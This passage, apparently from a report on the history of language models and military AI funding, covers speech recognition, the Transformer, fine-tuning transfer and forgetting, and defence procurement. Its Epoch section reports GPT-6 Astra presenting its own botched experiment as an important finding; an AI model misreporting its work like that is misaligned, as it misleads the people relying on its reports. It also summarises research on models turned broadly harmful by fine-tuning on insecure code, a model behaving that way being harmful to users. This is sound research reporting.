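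The tests also required data that everyone could use. In 1987 Jelinek visited Jack Schwartz, the DARPA office director who was then cutting off the office's expert-system contractors, and asked him to support a large public collection of American English. Schwartz gave the job to Wayne, and the result was the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. Jelinek thought IBM could not have built the collection itself because owners of useful text would have charged such a rich company too much.

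Machine learning researchers in nearly every field came to work this way, using public data, a hidden test and a table of scores. The image-recognition contest ImageNet, which convinced many of them in 2012 that neural networks worked, had the same format. Such tests probably helped statistical methods win, because a team could improve its score by adding data and computing power without persuading a committee that its theory of language was correct.

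The Autonomous Land Vehicle's demonstrations, by contrast, encouraged its builders to rely on features of one road. Speech tests could also be gamed, but the hidden recordings made it harder to succeed by preparing for particular examples. Many teams attempted the same task and explained their methods, so a good one could spread even if the system that used it was soon forgotten.

### The Transformer

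Trigram models have two serious weaknesses. They treat every word as unrelated to every other, so what they learn about "ship" doesn't help with "boat", and they ignore everything before the previous two words. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the University of Montreal addressed the first weakness by training a neural network to predict the next word. The network represented each word as a list of numbers, and words with similar uses ended up with similar lists.

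The solution to the second problem came from translation. Neural translation systems around 2014 read a sentence one word at a time and compressed it into a single list of numbers, which worked badly for long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio added a mechanism called attention, which let the system go back to the relevant words of the original as it produced each word of the translation.

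In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, mostly at Google, built a translation system almost entirely from attention and called it the Transformer. For every word, the network computes three lists of numbers, known as a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To update word *i*, it compares that word's query with the key of each word *j* and turns the results into weights with softmax, the formula that target recognisers use to turn scores into percentages:

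αᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ/√*d*)

Here *d* is the length of each key, and dividing by its square root stops the scores from becoming too extreme. The new representation of word *i* is the average of all the values, weighted by α.

To translate "The lorry missed the ferry because it had a flat tyre" into French, a system needs to work out whether "it" means the lorry or the ferry, because French pronouns take the gender of the noun they replace. A trained network can give "lorry" a large weight when it updates its representation of "it", however many words lie between them. The network repeats this process in several layers, so later layers can use connections found by earlier ones.

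None of this is specific to translation or even language. The network can also process all the words of a training sentence at once, whereas earlier systems had to take them in order. This suits parallel processors, so developers could train much larger models in the same time.

Google tested the Transformer on a public translation test from 2014, scored with BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. IBM researchers had invented BLEU in 2002, partly with DARPA's money. The Transformer scored 28.4 from English to German, more than two points above the previous best, and 41.8 from English to French after three and a half days of training on eight processors. These results were excellent for translation but gave little hint of what the design would later do.

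### The first GPT models

In the original Transformer, an encoder processed the foreign sentence, and a decoder produced the translation by predicting each word from the encoder's output and the words it had already produced. Removing the encoder leaves a plain language model. In terms of IBM's formula, this means dropping *P*(*F*|*E*) and keeping *P*(*E*).

In 2018, OpenAI trained its first GPT model to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books. The company then trained the model a little more on each of 12 language tasks, such as answering questions and judging whether one sentence followed from another, and it beat the best previous result on nine of them. Learning to predict words helped the model with a range of tasks, while most of the earlier systems had been designed for only one.

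GPT-2, in 2019, was larger, and OpenAI tested it without further training. It could attempt a task if doing the task was the natural way to continue the text it was given. For instance, after a few pairs of French and English sentences, the most likely continuation of a new French sentence is its English translation. GPT-2 did this badly, scoring 11.5 BLEU from French to English. GPT-3, in 2020, had more than 100 times as many weights. It scored 39.2 on the same test when given some examples, although only about 7% of the words in its training data were not English. It could also do simple arithmetic, write passable news stories and answer general-knowledge questions.

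The Georgetown project, IBM's second formula and the Transformer were all developed for translation. For GPT-3, translation was one of many abilities, and nobody had trained the model specifically to do it.

### Why predicting words requires broad knowledge

IBM's trigram models also predicted the next word, but they were not general. After "The capital of France is", a trigram model can use only the words "France is", which could just as well come from a sentence about France's president or its weather. The task was the same in 2020 as in 1980, but models had become broader because they could use much more of the preceding text and because developers had far more text and computing power.

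But the task still mattered, since more computing power would not have made a tank recogniser general. One can see why by asking what each system still has to learn once it has learned the easy part. A language model soon learns spelling and common phrases, and after that it can improve its predictions only by learning something else:

- "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air pressure is …" requires some physics.
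- "She had told nobody about the letter, so when he mentioned it she felt …" requires some idea of how people think.
- "Seventeen lorries set out and five broke down, so the number that arrived was …" requires subtraction.

Learning the physics or arithmetic that helps predict one sentence improves a language model's average score only slightly. But a large collection of text contains millions of such sentences on every subject people write about, so training keeps rewarding new knowledge. A model may memorise some answers instead of learning the physics or arithmetic, but as the text grows more varied, memorising becomes less useful compared with learning the general pattern.

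A recogniser trained to name ten vehicles stops learning much sooner. If the vehicles are equally common, the label on each image provides at most log₂10, or about 3.3, bits of information. Once the network labels nearly all its images correctly, it has almost no error left to reduce.

Text also has the advantage that nobody needs to label it. When a model is trained to predict the next word, the correct answer is already in the text, so every written page provides training examples.

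### Sutton's bitter lesson and a reply

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, drew a general conclusion from this kind of history in his short March 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years, the most effective AI methods had been general ones that could make use of more computation. Researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which was satisfying and helped at first, but progress then stalled. As computers became cheaper, simpler methods based on search or learning overtook these programs. His examples were chess, Go, computer vision and speech recognition.

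Sutton wrote that statistical methods beat methods based on human knowledge in DARPA's speech recognition competition of the 1970s. But Harpy, the system that came closest to DARPA's targets, used a hand-built grammar and left out the probabilities used by Dragon, a statistical system. Jelinek calls Dragon clearly the best of the systems, but he led the rival group that used the same approach. Statistical methods won convincingly only in the 1980s, when faster computers and shared data had become available. This history fits Sutton's argument, because the method based on human knowledge did better in the short run and lost in the long run.

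The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that successful image-recognition networks also depended on human ingenuity, since their designers had built in the fact that an object stays the same when it moves to another part of the picture. People also have to collect and label the data. Brooks thought it unwise to rely on ever more computing power when chips were improving more slowly and training used so much energy.

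Brooks is right that people kept designing things. The Transformer was a clever design, and simply running a trigram model on a bigger computer would never have produced GPT-3. But its designers built in hardly anything about grammar or the meanings of words. They designed a network that could learn such things efficiently from data, which is much closer to what Sutton recommended than to Georgetown's six rules. Sutton's lesson applies only to methods that can turn more computation into knowledge. Strategic Computing had already demonstrated this limit, when much faster computers did almost nothing for expert systems.

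If Sutton is broadly right, the features that get a narrow system working soonest are often useless for other tasks. The developers of the speech recogniser Harpy built it around a network of permitted sentences, which was no use for translation, and left out the probabilities that proved useful for a wide range of tasks.

### Who deserves the credit

| Contribution | Who did the work | Who paid |
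|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov models for speech | Carnegie Mellon, IBM | DARPA, IBM |
| Language models for speech and translation | IBM | IBM, with DARPA supporting later work |
| Shared tests and data | DARPA, the National Bureau of Standards, the University of Pennsylvania | Mostly the US government |
| Neural language models and attention | University of Montreal | Mostly Canadian public funds |
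| The Transformer | Google, with a student from the University of Toronto | Google |
| The first GPT models | OpenAI | OpenAI's donors and investors |

Military funding was important in the first half of this history and nearly absent from the second. It may have begun earlier than the table suggests, since Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* traces hidden Markov models to government-sponsored cryptography research in the 1960s.

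The language model would probably have appeared without DARPA. IBM started its speech group for commercial reasons, attended DARPA's meetings without competing, and continued its work after DARPA stopped in 1976. Its researchers knew information theory, and their formula was a fairly direct application of it. IBM did benefit from DARPA's spending when it hired James Baker and his wife Janet, who had worked on speech at Carnegie Mellon. The Bakers later left and founded Dragon Systems, which sold dictation software and also received DARPA contracts.

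Without DARPA, its tests and data would have been harder to replace. IBM had little reason to help its competitors, and few universities could have afforded large collections of recordings. Somebody would probably have organised public tests eventually, as the creators of ImageNet did for pictures, but perhaps years later. *ARPA and SCI* argues that an agency like DARPA can speed up a technology that is nearly ready but cannot force one that isn't. Language technology fits this pattern. Ten years of generous funding achieved little in the 1950s and 1960s, when computers were far less powerful and nobody had a workable method, while funding in the 1980s helped spread a method that already worked.

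By 2017 the research did not depend on any single sponsor. Google wanted better translation for its own products, video games had created a market for fast parallel processors, and the web provided text for training. If OpenAI had not built GPT, somebody else would probably have built something similar within a few years, since by early 2018 Google researchers had already used a Transformer without an encoder to write summaries, and several other groups were training networks on plain text and adapting them to other tasks.

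### What the sponsors expected

GPT-3 appeared 66 years after the Georgetown demonstration and 49 years after DARPA began its speech programme. Nobody who paid for the early work predicted this result. Dostert promised translation. Wayne's *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* describes DARPA's aim in 1991 as producing components that the Pentagon could combine or quickly tailor for specific applications. IBM wanted its customers to need more computing power. Language models did eventually create enormous demand for it, but mostly for chips made by other companies.

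The researchers did not foresee that their methods would become general either. Jelinek's group considered its trigram model crude and felt sure that a grammar-based approach would be better. In 2009 Jelinek told an audience of language researchers that speech recognition and translation were still very far from solved. He said this was good because their students would not have to find a new field mid-career.

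This history is good evidence that methods from narrow, partly military work can end up in a general system. It is much weaker evidence that any particular programme is likely to have this effect, because one finds the link by tracing a success backwards. Someone guessing in the 1980s which part of Strategic Computing would contribute most to general-purpose AI might well have chosen the generic expert system, since that was the part DARPA had intended to be general.

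## What training on narrow tasks does to a model that is already general

A target recogniser starts with random weights, so everything it can do comes from its narrow training. But a language model can already do thousands of things before anyone specialises it. Training it on one kind of task might improve its performance only on that task, improve its performance on others too, or damage abilities it already had.

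DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, was an early sign that training a model on many tasks does not always help it learn new ones. DeepMind trained this single Transformer on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Gato used the same weights for all of them and reached at least half of an expert's score on about 450. DeepMind kept a few tasks out of the training, then gave Gato some demonstrations of each. Its earlier training helped it learn some of these tasks, but an untrained network learned an Atari boxing game better than Gato did, perhaps because the game looked so different from everything Gato had seen.

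### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Developers usually specialise a language model in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect questions with worked answers and train the model to imitate the answers. Suppose the question is how much fuel 12 lorries need to drive 250 km if each burns 30 litres per 100 km. The worked answer might be "Each lorry needs 75 litres, so 12 lorries need 900 litres." Training adjusts the weights to reduce

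−Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *x* is the question and *y*ₜ is word *t* of the worked answer. This is the same next-word prediction that produced the model, but on a much smaller and narrower collection of text.

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model writes its own answers and a program checks them. Suppose it writes eight answers to the fuel question and three of them end in the correct figure, 900. Each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, so the average reward is 0.375. A common method called GRPO compares each answer's reward with this average, then adjusts the model's weights to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to write out a solution, but a program must be able to check whether an answer is correct. Developers therefore rely heavily on mathematics, where a program can compare numbers,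 and on code, which it can run.

If all eight answers are wrong, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. Reinforcement learning of this kind can only strengthen what a model already gets right occasionally, so it depends heavily on the original training.

### A card game with new rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts text and pictures. In one task, a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. In the other, it had to follow directions through real city streets. After a first round of imitation, the researchers continued training with either more imitation or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computing for both. They then changed part of the task.

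| Change after training | Before (%) | After more imitation (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, queen and king count as 11, 12 and 13, not 10 | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| The model must answer "left" or "right", not "north" or "east" | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| The cards are red, not black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| The streets are in cities around the world, not New York | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

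The first two rows use text versions of the tasks, and the last two use versions with pictures. The second row shows the percentage of correct steps, and the others show the percentage of games or routes completed.

Imitation made the model worse under every changed condition, while reinforcement learning made it better. But the conditions changed only slightly. A card player who learns that a king is now worth 13 is still playing the same game. Even the better model usually lost, with a score of 15%. The experiment is more like the radar tests with new viewing angles than like a tank recogniser learning to plan supplies.

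Reinforcement learning also needed a suitable starting point. When Chu and colleagues applied it to the card game without imitation training first, every attempt failed, because the model rambled and the checking program could not find an answer to reward. The method also failed when they started from a model that had too much imitation training and could not stop using the old rule.

### From mathematics to other subjects

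A harder test is whether training on one subject helps with another. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, only on mathematics. They trained one copy to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, and another by reinforcement learning on the same problems. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

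| Type of test | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, code and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Both methods taught the model mathematics and seem to have improved its reasoning elsewhere. However, much of the gain in the second row comes from a single planning test, on which the original model scored 10.7% and both trained models scored above 65%. The original model may have scored low partly because it wasn't giving its answers in the form the test expected. Without that test, imitation barely raises the average, from 36.6 to 37.5, while reinforcement learning still raises it to 46.2. In programming, imitation lowered the score from 29.7 to 21.9, while reinforcement learning raised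 it to 40.6.

Imitation also seriously damaged simpler abilities. The model's score on a test of following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3 after it imitated mathematical solutions. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's word choice much more than reinforcement learning did, including many words unrelated to the problem. Reinforcement learning mostly affected words that connect steps of an argument, such as "but" and "so". This makes sense because in reinforcement learning the model practises on text it wrote itself, whereas imitation pulls it towards someone else's writing style.

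### Whether the method is what matters

Later work partly supports this contrast. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then tested it on ordinary mathematics problems. The model scored 13% before training, 55% after imitation and 65% after reinforcement learning. The original score was low largely because the model did not format its answers as the test required, which imitation taught it to do. The paper therefore attributes the transfer to the reinforcement stage.

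Learning how to lay out its reasoning can improve a model's results, which can look like learning to reason. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which as few as ten worked examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's results. The model could hardly have learned mathematics from ten faulty examples, so it presumably learned to present its reasoning in a way that let it use what it already knew.

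Other researchers think the comparisons have been unfair to imitation. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues used examples without long written-out reasoning and that Huan and colleagues trained for a fairly short time. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, looked at the amount of data. A model in reinforcement learning writes many answers during training, so it may learn from far more correct solutions than a model that imitates a fixed set. When Hou and colleagues gave both methods the same total budget of generated answers, imitation generalised as well as reinforcement learning, and it generalised better when the examples were also carefully mixed.

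The claim in Chu and colleagues' title therefore looks too strong. Imitating examples often makes a model narrower when they are few and alike, but using many varied examples can avoid this. Reinforcement learning is probably safer for someone who has only a narrow task, because training on the model's own answers keeps it closer to what it could already do.

### How far the gains spread

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by reinforcement learning on 5,000 mathematics problems. The problems included almost no programming, yet the model's score on a programming test rose from 58.5% to 82.9%. Its score on MATH500, a mathematics test, rose from 71.6% to 79.8%.

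The researchers trained another copy on 5,000 ordinary chat requests. No program can check these answers, so a second network, a reward model, scored them by predicting which ones people would prefer. This copy did almost as well as the first on both tests, with 82.3% in programming and 79.2% in mathematics, and was much better at conversation. On a test that compares a model's replies with those of another model, the original won 4.3% of the time, the copy trained on mathematics 29.9% and the copy trained on chat 61.2%. Training on questions with one right answer improved replies to open-ended requests, but much less than training on such requests did.

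About 1,000 chat requests were enough for most of the improvement in mathematics and code. So few can hardly have taught the model algebra or Python, so it must have learned both from its original training text, and the later training made it better at using them. Its reasoning improved as well as its formatting. When Yin and colleagues sorted the mistakes on MATH500, they found that training on mathematics reduced reasoning errors from 26.6% to 19.6% of all problems, while correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer fell only from 1.8% to 0.6%.

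Transfer also works better in some directions than others. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), which used the same 4B model, training on any of four subjects improved mathematics, but logic and puzzles hardly improved unless the researchers trained the model on them. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports that training a model to choose the best of several mathematical answers also helped it choose between programs, while training on programs did little for mathematics. *ROSS* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger model with 35 billion weights. Extra training on mathematics raised every measured score for code and instruction following, but extra training on code left mathematics about level, with one test down 1.8 points and two others up 1.6 and 2.7.

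Language models therefore show some of the generalisation that target recognisers lack, since training on one subject can improve performance on another that the training did not include. Training on mathematics may transfer so well because careful step-by-step reasoning is useful in many subjects, or because the models' earlier training included a lot of mathematics. The experiments do not show which explanation is correct. They also used fairly small open models, and the largest commercial ones may behave differently.

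### Forgetting

A model uses the same weights for every task, but fine-tuning on one task adjusts them only to reduce errors on that task. If a change improves the model's answers about fuel but ruins its French, the training objective doesn't penalise the damage. Researchers call severe damage of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

Training a general model on a narrow task can drastically reduce its other abilities. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) reports an experiment in which Llama3-8B was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its score on that task rose from 82% to 89%, but its average on four general tests fell from 62% to 14%, and its programming score fell from 59% to zero. Testing the model only on the task it was trained for would not have revealed these losses.

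Developers can limit the damage by leaving the original weights alone. In a method called LoRA, they freeze each large table of weights *W* and add the product of two much thinner tables:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, or one for every 256 in the original. In the experiment with Llama3-8B, LoRA kept the general average at 62% while raising the score on the new task to 87%.

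LoRA doesn't always help. For *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), researchers trained a model on official clinical guidelines and tested it on five other sets of questions. Adjusting all the weights lowered its average score by 1.9 points with one set of training texts and by 4.7 with a more varied set. The losses were larger with LoRA, including over 11 points in following instructions.

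Another approach is to merge the specialised weights with those of an existing model, a kind of averaging. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) tested this with German medical models, comparing them with the original models on general knowledge, science, arithmetic and common sense. In all eight combinations of model family and size, the merged model matched or beat the original model's average score. Engineers can therefore often manage the risk of forgetting, as long as they test abilities unrelated to the new task.

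### When flawed code changes behaviour

Narrow training can also make a model behave harmfully outside the task it was trained on. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on programming answers that contained security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and harmful replies to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model specialised for code.

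Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the request presented it as educational. Flawed code alone therefore cannot explain the change. A plausible explanation is that a malicious or careless assistant would give insecure code to someone who has not asked for it, and training strengthened that general character instead of just the habit of writing insecure code.

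A target recogniser could not fail like this, because it has no general behaviour to change. If engineers train it on wrong labels, it mislabels vehicles. A language model is broad enough that reasoning learned from mathematics can help it with code, but this breadth also means that bad examples can affect more of its behaviour.

### The breadth and unevenness of models in 2026

The best commercial models now do some work that used to require specialised AI. In 2025 OpenAI described GPT-4b micro, a separate model it had trained on protein data with added information about the proteins' evolution and function. In November 2026, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that OpenAI's general GPT-6 models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code.

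The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the laboratory results in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). In one experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19%, but the comparison is rough because the experiments were separate. In another experiment, the GPT-6 models rewrote parts of small antibodies, and 128 of 182 new sequences worked.

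On a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature, OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a good specialised program. GPT-6.2 scored slightly lower than RFdiffusion. General models have caught up with RFdiffusion on part of what it was built to do, and may be overtaking it, but specialised models still did some of the work in the laboratory experiment.

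The same generation of models can fail at things most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and all the variants in a group. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text.

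Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail at simple things in general. Its results are still a fair warning to anyone who needs the same answer every time. The best five models could solve every group of questions at least once in four attempts, so their problem was mostly inconsistency rather than a missing ability.

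General models also fall short at ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it applies to its employees. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of the models met it, not even GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which lead Epoch's index of standard tests.

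*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes failures in an earlier round, in which the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of Epoch's criteria on average. Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered graphic when asked for one in Epoch's style, despite having many examples to follow. The models did best on clearly defined work, and Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

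Reinforcement learning on checkable answers may be part of the reason. A program can check whether a calculation is right, but not whether an experiment was worth running or a graphic is easy to read. Yin and colleagues' results fit this, since the copy trained on mathematics programmed as well as the copy trained on chat but was much worse at conversation. But this kind of training cannot be the whole explanation, because leading companies also train on open-ended tasks, and judgement may be harder to learn.

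### A defence model built on a commercial one

*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial language model trained for defence work in South Korea. The team continued the model's next-word training on military doctrine and government documents, then had it imitate answers based on doctrine and ten years of defence news, and finally trained it to prefer better answers to worse ones. They report that it did well on defence questions and remained competitive on general abilities. The model therefore kept its breadth, but these results don't show that it became broader.

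A ministry might not need to teach a good commercial model much published doctrine. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested models on military rules, such as when soldiers may fire and how they must identify targets. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and several other commercial models, all now old, scored above 93% in most categories. They were weaker on moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners. Special training would add more where the knowledge is not public, such as the condition of a particular fleet or how one headquarters writes its orders.

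Most of that knowledge would be of little use in other work, since knowing which depot holds tank engines does not help anyone write a contract or diagnose an illness. Improvements in reasoning could carry over to more tasks. If the ministry used reinforcement learning on supply plans, with a program to check that every unit received enough fuel on time, the model might also get better at planning railway timetables or hospital rotas. The experiments with mathematics make this plausible, but those with logic and puzzles are a reason to test it first. The ministry would also have to check for forgetting, and for changes in behaviour if its examples rewarded deception or carelessness.

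Either way, the model's breadth would come from its original training. A network with random weights could not read the questions in the same supply exercises, so it would never produce a correct plan, and reinforcement learning would have nothing to reward. The commercial model can start learning from them because it already understands English, arithmetic and roughly what a lorry is.

Narrow tasks can still help in building more general AI. Commercial developers improve their models partly by training them on large numbers of narrow, checkable problems, and good military planning exercises could be a useful addition. But these exercises would be a small share of the total, and somebody would first have to build a general model that could learn from them.

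## What military sponsors ask for and how it shapes research

Armed forces usually start with a particular problem and seldom try to buy a system that can do everything. Almost every step in developing equipment to solve that problem tends to narrow the range of things the system can do, often for good reasons.

### From a mission need to a fielded system

Procedures differ between countries and change often, but the sequence is broadly the same. Suppose a navy wants to find mines in harbours.

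1. The navy describes a mission need, which is to find mines faster and without risking divers. Better sonar, a robot or a different route for its ships might all meet this need.
2. Its staff turn the need into a requirement that suppliers can price and testers can check. For example, an underwater vehicle must find 95% of six listed types of mine on a sandy seabed, with at most one false alarm an hour, using a computer that draws 30 watts.
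3. The navy signs a contract with a supplier and pays in stages as the vehicle passes its tests.
4. Crews take the vehicle to sea, where they rely on it and maintain it for years.

Most of the breadth disappears in the second step. A diver can wonder what a strange object is, but the requirement covers only six types of mine. A supplier that also teaches the vehicle to inspect ships' hulls earns nothing extra and may lose the contract to a cheaper rival.

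The third step narrows the system further because staged payments reward whatever passes the next test, as the milestones did in the land vehicle project. Research contracts can also stage payments. CLARA, a DARPA programme on highly reliable AI, ties them to demonstrations, reports and participation in events such as hackathons, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*.

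Broad systems are also much more expensive to test. A navy that wants to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, because a system that failed once in 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of passing them all (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This may be affordable for one task, but testing 1,000 unrelated tasks to the same standard would take 3 million trials, because success at finding mines is poor evidence of skill at translating orders.

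Mathematical proof can replace some of this testing. According to DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), a call for research proposals, the agency's preferred way to make software resilient is "formal methods". These techniques produce software along with computer-checkable evidence that it does what it should and nothing that it shouldn't. But engineers can prove only that a program meets a written specification. They can specify that a vehicle must never leave a marked area, though nobody knows how to write a complete specification for giving a commander good advice.

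Size is another constraint. At one byte per weight, a recogniser with 25 million weights takes up 25 megabytes, while a language model with 100 billion weights takes up 100 gigabytes and uses far more electricity. A headquarters can house the larger model or connect to one elsewhere, but a missile has little room or power to spare, and an enemy may jam its radio link.

Sponsors extend narrow systems, usually by one neighbouring task at a time. DARPA (2026) reported in July that an AI agent was controlling a modified F-16 fighter in test flights under human supervision. An earlier agent had flown an experimental jet in a dogfight. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that mock dogfights at close range are now routine and that the next step is combat beyond visual range. Adding that task would make the system a more complete fighter pilot, but people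 chose the task, and it is still air combat.

Breadth would be most useful in the fourth step, when the system meets situations that the requirement doesn't cover. For example, an enemy that learns which six types of mine the vehicle can find has good reason to lay a seventh type. Breadth would also help in the first step, when staff are still deciding what kind of solution they need, and in any headquarters where the work changes from day to day. But staff cannot list the surprises they want a system to handle. They could test the vehicle on mines that the supplier has never seen, but this would reward some generality only in finding mines.

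### Licklider's open-ended support

Much of the research funding in the early decades of AI did not work like procurement. The US Air Force paid for almost all of the work on the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw that proved theorems in logic. Newell and Simon followed it with the General Problem Solver, designed to solve a range of problems the way a person would. According to the National Research Council, the air force and navy paid for most of this group's work until the early 1960s. Military sponsors were therefore funding an attempt at generality, on a small scale, before DARPA had an AI programme.

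The scale of military sponsorship changed in 1962, when DARPA, then called ARPA, set up its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. He argued that AI was essential to future systems for commanding and controlling forces, but he interpreted this broadly enough to include problem solving, language, pattern recognition, theorem proving and robots.

Licklider and his immediate successors mainly supported laboratories rather than ordering products from them. The largest were at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. Project MAC at MIT, which developed ways for many people to share one computer, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. For 10 to 15 years, leading researchers could treat their work as having almost no immediate applications.

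This money turned AI into an academic discipline with its own research centres and a steady supply of graduates. It also paid for Shakey, a box-pushing robot whose planning method outlasted the robot itself. Outside AI, DARPA's *ARPANET* (2020) traces the internet to work that began under Licklider and led to the network's first message between two distant computers in October 1969.

Researchers given freedom did not always move towards generality. At Stanford, Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Bruce Buchanan built DENDRAL, a very narrow program that worked out the structure of organic molecules from chemical measurements. NASA funded it first, and DARPA later. DENDRAL rivalled expert chemists on certain classes of compound and inspired the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. The more general programs of the period could solve puzzles and plan a robot's movements in prepared rooms,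 but nobody knew how to give them the breadth of a human mind.

### The Mansfield Amendment and after

In 1969 Lawrence Roberts took over IPTO and gave AI a formal programme with its own budget lines, which officials had to justify to the Pentagon and Congress. That year, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, partly because of public concern about the military's influence on universities. The amendment limited the Pentagon to funding research of "direct and apparent" use to a specific military function. Congress softened the wording a year later, but DARPA's managers still had to explain how AI research would help the armed forces.

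The three main laboratories lost little money at first, according to the National Research Council, but DARPA asked them for more reports and more tangible results. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report for Britain's research council that was sceptical about AI and especially critical of robotics. A Pentagon panel raised some of the same questions, and DARPA moved money out of robotics. This hurt SRI, the institute that had built the robot Shakey.

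Over the longer run, stressing military usefulness brought in more money. The table shows US federal spending on AI research during the first years of Strategic Computing.

| | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $44 million | $86 million |
| Applied research | $62 million | $188 million |
| Pentagon's share of basic research | 73% | 59% |
| Pentagon's share of applied research | 92% | 95% |

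Funding for applied research tripled, but funding for basic research also nearly doubled, so applied work did not simply take money from basic work. The National Research Council warns that these budget categories are somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence. The growth in basic research did not last at DARPA, whose annual budget for basic research in the information sciences fell from $35 million to $22 million between 1991 and 1996.

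Funding tied to specific missions also produced some reusable ideas. Hearsay-II, a system from DARPA's speech programme of the 1970s, divided its knowledge of speech among separate modules. Each module wrote its hypotheses to a shared database, called a blackboard, where the others could use or correct them. Researchers later applied this design to problems unrelated to speech.

Both open-ended and mission-tied funding contributed to language models, so their history does not fit neatly with the view that the first leads towards general intelligence and the second leads away from it. The shared speech tests that helped statistical methods spread belonged to the mission-tied period. Open-ended funding contributed too. Raj Reddy, who led Carnegie Mellon's speech research, had trained at Stanford under John McCarthy when ARPA's support was at its most generous, and the internet later supplied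 much of the text that developers used to train language models. Open-ended support seems to have been better at producing researchers and infrastructure, and mission-tied support at showing which methods worked.

### Whether "basic research" hides military purposes

The Pentagon still funds much work that it labels basic research, meaning research without specific applications in mind. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) argue that this label obscures how closely the work is tied to war. They collected 7,187 documents from calls for research proposals by DARPA and other Pentagon bodies between 2007 and 2023, used software to search and group them, and read a selection closely.

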